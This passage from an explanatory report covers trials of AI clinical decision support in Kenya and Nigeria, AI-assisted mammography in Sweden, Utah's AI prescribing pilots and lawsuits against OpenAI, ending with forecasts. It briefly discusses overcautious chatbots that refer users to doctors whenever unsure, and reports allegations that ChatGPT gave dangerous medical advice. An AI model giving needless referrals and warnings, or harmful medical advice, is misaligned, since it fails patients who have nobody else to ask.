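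Two studies tested AI Consult. OpenAI paid for the first, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), which gave the tool to about half of Penda's clinicians. The second, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial designed to measure the tool's effect on patients. It counted treatment failures within 14 days, with experts judging each case.

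*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test of a similar tool in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and revised it after reading the AI's comments. A physician then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which.

| | Patients or visits | Judged from written notes | Judged from the patients |
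|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (Korom and colleagues) | 39,849 | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without; could be chance |
| Kenya (Agweyu and colleagues) | 9,691 | Better diagnoses, treatment plans and records | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without; could be chance |
| Nigeria (Abaluck and colleagues) | 660 | Academic doctors preferred the plans written with AI | Physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement |

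In all three studies, the AI's benefits appeared larger in the written notes than in the patients. A model trained on text is good at making notes complete and consistent, and a reviewer who sees only the notes will reward that. But if the health worker never noticed a swollen liver, both the AI and the reviewer will miss it. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by giving the AI the symptoms the physician had recorded. Its comments improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

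Agweyu and colleagues' result is more encouraging than the raw percentages suggest. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients with AI and only 24 without. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with AI, though the true effect could plausibly range from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The model cost four cents per patient, so preventing one failure would cost about $8 in computing. At that price, the tool would be worth using even if the benefit were much smaller, provided it does no harm. An independent review found no sign of harm.

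Clinicians also limited how much the AI helped. Experts judged over 90 percent of a sample of AI Consult's red alerts to be safe and mostly or entirely appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them. In Nigeria, about half of the AI's suggestions on tests and drugs moved the plan away from the physician's, and health workers were barely better than chance at choosing the good ones. Having a person check the AI does not protect patients much if that person can't tell good advice from bad. More experienced doctors might do better, but the clinics that most need help have few of them.

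### Breast screening in Sweden

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software looks for something in an image. The largest trial took place in Sweden's public screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women.

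Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer and sent most images to one radiologist and those with the highest risk to two. It also marked suspicious areas. The researchers then waited two years to see how many women developed a cancer that screening had missed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
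| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do. The same number of radiologists could therefore read almost 80 percent more mammograms.

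It is less certain whether the AI saves lives. Based on the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while 82 and 93 appeared over the next two years. So the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may prevent deaths ten years from now, but some might never have done any harm, in which case the women who had them were treated unnecessarily. The trial was too short to show how many of the cancers were harmless.

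How the AI reached these women matters as much for the Varian rule as what it found. Sweden invites all women between 40 and 74 to screening, so rich and poor got the AI at the same time, and a woman couldn't tell from her appointment whether software would read her images. Nobody had to own a device, think of a question or describe a symptom. Many Swedish regions have already started using the system. As with vaccines, a public programme made the luxury stage unnecessary, so a forecaster would not have learned about it by watching what rich patients bought.

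### What advice cannot replace

Mammography also shows how much medicine depends on things other than software. The programme needs X-ray machines, people to operate them, and surgeons and drugs for the women who turn out to have cancer. The World Health Organization estimated that about 4.5 billion people lacked full coverage of essential health services in 2021. Someone in a village without a clinic can learn from a chatbot that a lump needs a biopsy, but still needs a clinician to perform it.

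These parts of medicine become cheaper at very different rates. Many drugs cost little once their patents expire, and a basic blood test can cost a few dollars, so both can spread as manufactured goods do. An operation takes hours of skilled work by several people, and nursing takes even more, so their prices tend to rise with wages. If AI makes diagnosis nearly free, more people will learn that they need this care, and queues for it could grow. The extra tests in the Chinese experiment were a small example of this.

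Better advice can still save scarce care for those who need it. Someone who learns that a rash is harmless frees an appointment for someone else. But an AI that refers people to a doctor whenever it is unsure adds to the demand for appointments. It is also more useful to rich patients who already have good care and can reach a doctor with a phone call than to people who have no doctor and can do little with the advice to see one.

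### Permission to prescribe

Many patients know what they need and require a doctor only to authorise it. In the United States, state and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. In January 2026 Utah waived its rules for Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a human doctor.

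Doctors reviewed every renewal in the first phase, but in July the company expected to drop the reviews soon. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board, who had learned of the programme from the news, had asked the state in March to stop it because even a familiar drug can have side effects or interact with a new one. The state's oversight board for the programme consisted of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

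According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), Utah went further in October by authorising an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor still reviewing every case. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by four companies and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI.

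How much these pilots widen access depends on how much review by doctors they require. If a doctor needs two minutes to check a renewal that would otherwise take a 15-minute appointment, one doctor can serve about seven times as many patients, though the price still rises with doctors' wages. Without reviews, doctors' time no longer limits the number of patients served, but there is no doctor who might catch a mistake. Acne and routine renewals are sensible places to start because errors are rarely fatal, but they are much simpler than the cases for which rich people assemble several specialists.

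### Who answers for a mistake

A doctor who gives reckless advice can lose their licence, and a patient who is harmed can sue. It is less clear who is responsible for a chatbot's advice. A California law from October 2025 bars AI companies from suggesting that a licensed professional is providing their chatbot's care. OpenAI and Anthropic offer much of a doctor's knowledge but don't accept a doctor's duties, and both design their models to refer people to professionals for personal medical decisions.

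Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. Tech Policy Press reported that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry and had built "industry-leading age-specific protections," but protections for children do little for an adult who gets bad advice about a drug.

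If the states win, companies will have a stronger reason to make their models more accurate, but also to make them give more warnings and refer more users to doctors. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests what those extra warnings and referrals would lead to. Making companies liable when a chatbot causes harm by saying too little, as well as when it gives harmful advice, would be fairer to people who have nobody else to ask, but it would be much harder to prove in court that a chatbot should have said more. Utah's approach of allowing specific tasks under supervision seems more promising, because the state can compare the AI's errors with doctors' before it allows the next task.

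### How much of the team has arrived

Medical advice from AI has spread quickly. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 230 million people, nearly 3 percent of the world's population, discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. Rich people had private doctors long before ChatGPT existed, but they got medical AI almost no earlier than other people did. Penda's patients, mostly from low- and middle-income parts of Nairobi, had an AI checking their clinician's decisions in early 2025, before most wealthy Americans' doctors used anything similar.

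An AI that leads the conversation can now match a primary care doctor at listing possible diagnoses, but it does not yet match a doctor who can examine the patient, order tests and notice missed pills. Concierge care has shown no clear effect on survival among insured patients, so a cheap equivalent would mainly save most people time and worry. That is worth having, but a poor person with untreated high blood pressure would gain far more from an ordinary clinic and cheap tablets.

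There is about a 70 percent chance that by the end of 2028 at least one American state will let an AI issue some first prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. There is about a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2029 a randomised trial with at least 5,000 patients will report, as its main result, that a language model significantly reduced deaths, hospital admissions or treatment failures. That estimate includes trials in which the model works through clinicians. For trials in which patients use the model on their own, the chance is about 20 percent.
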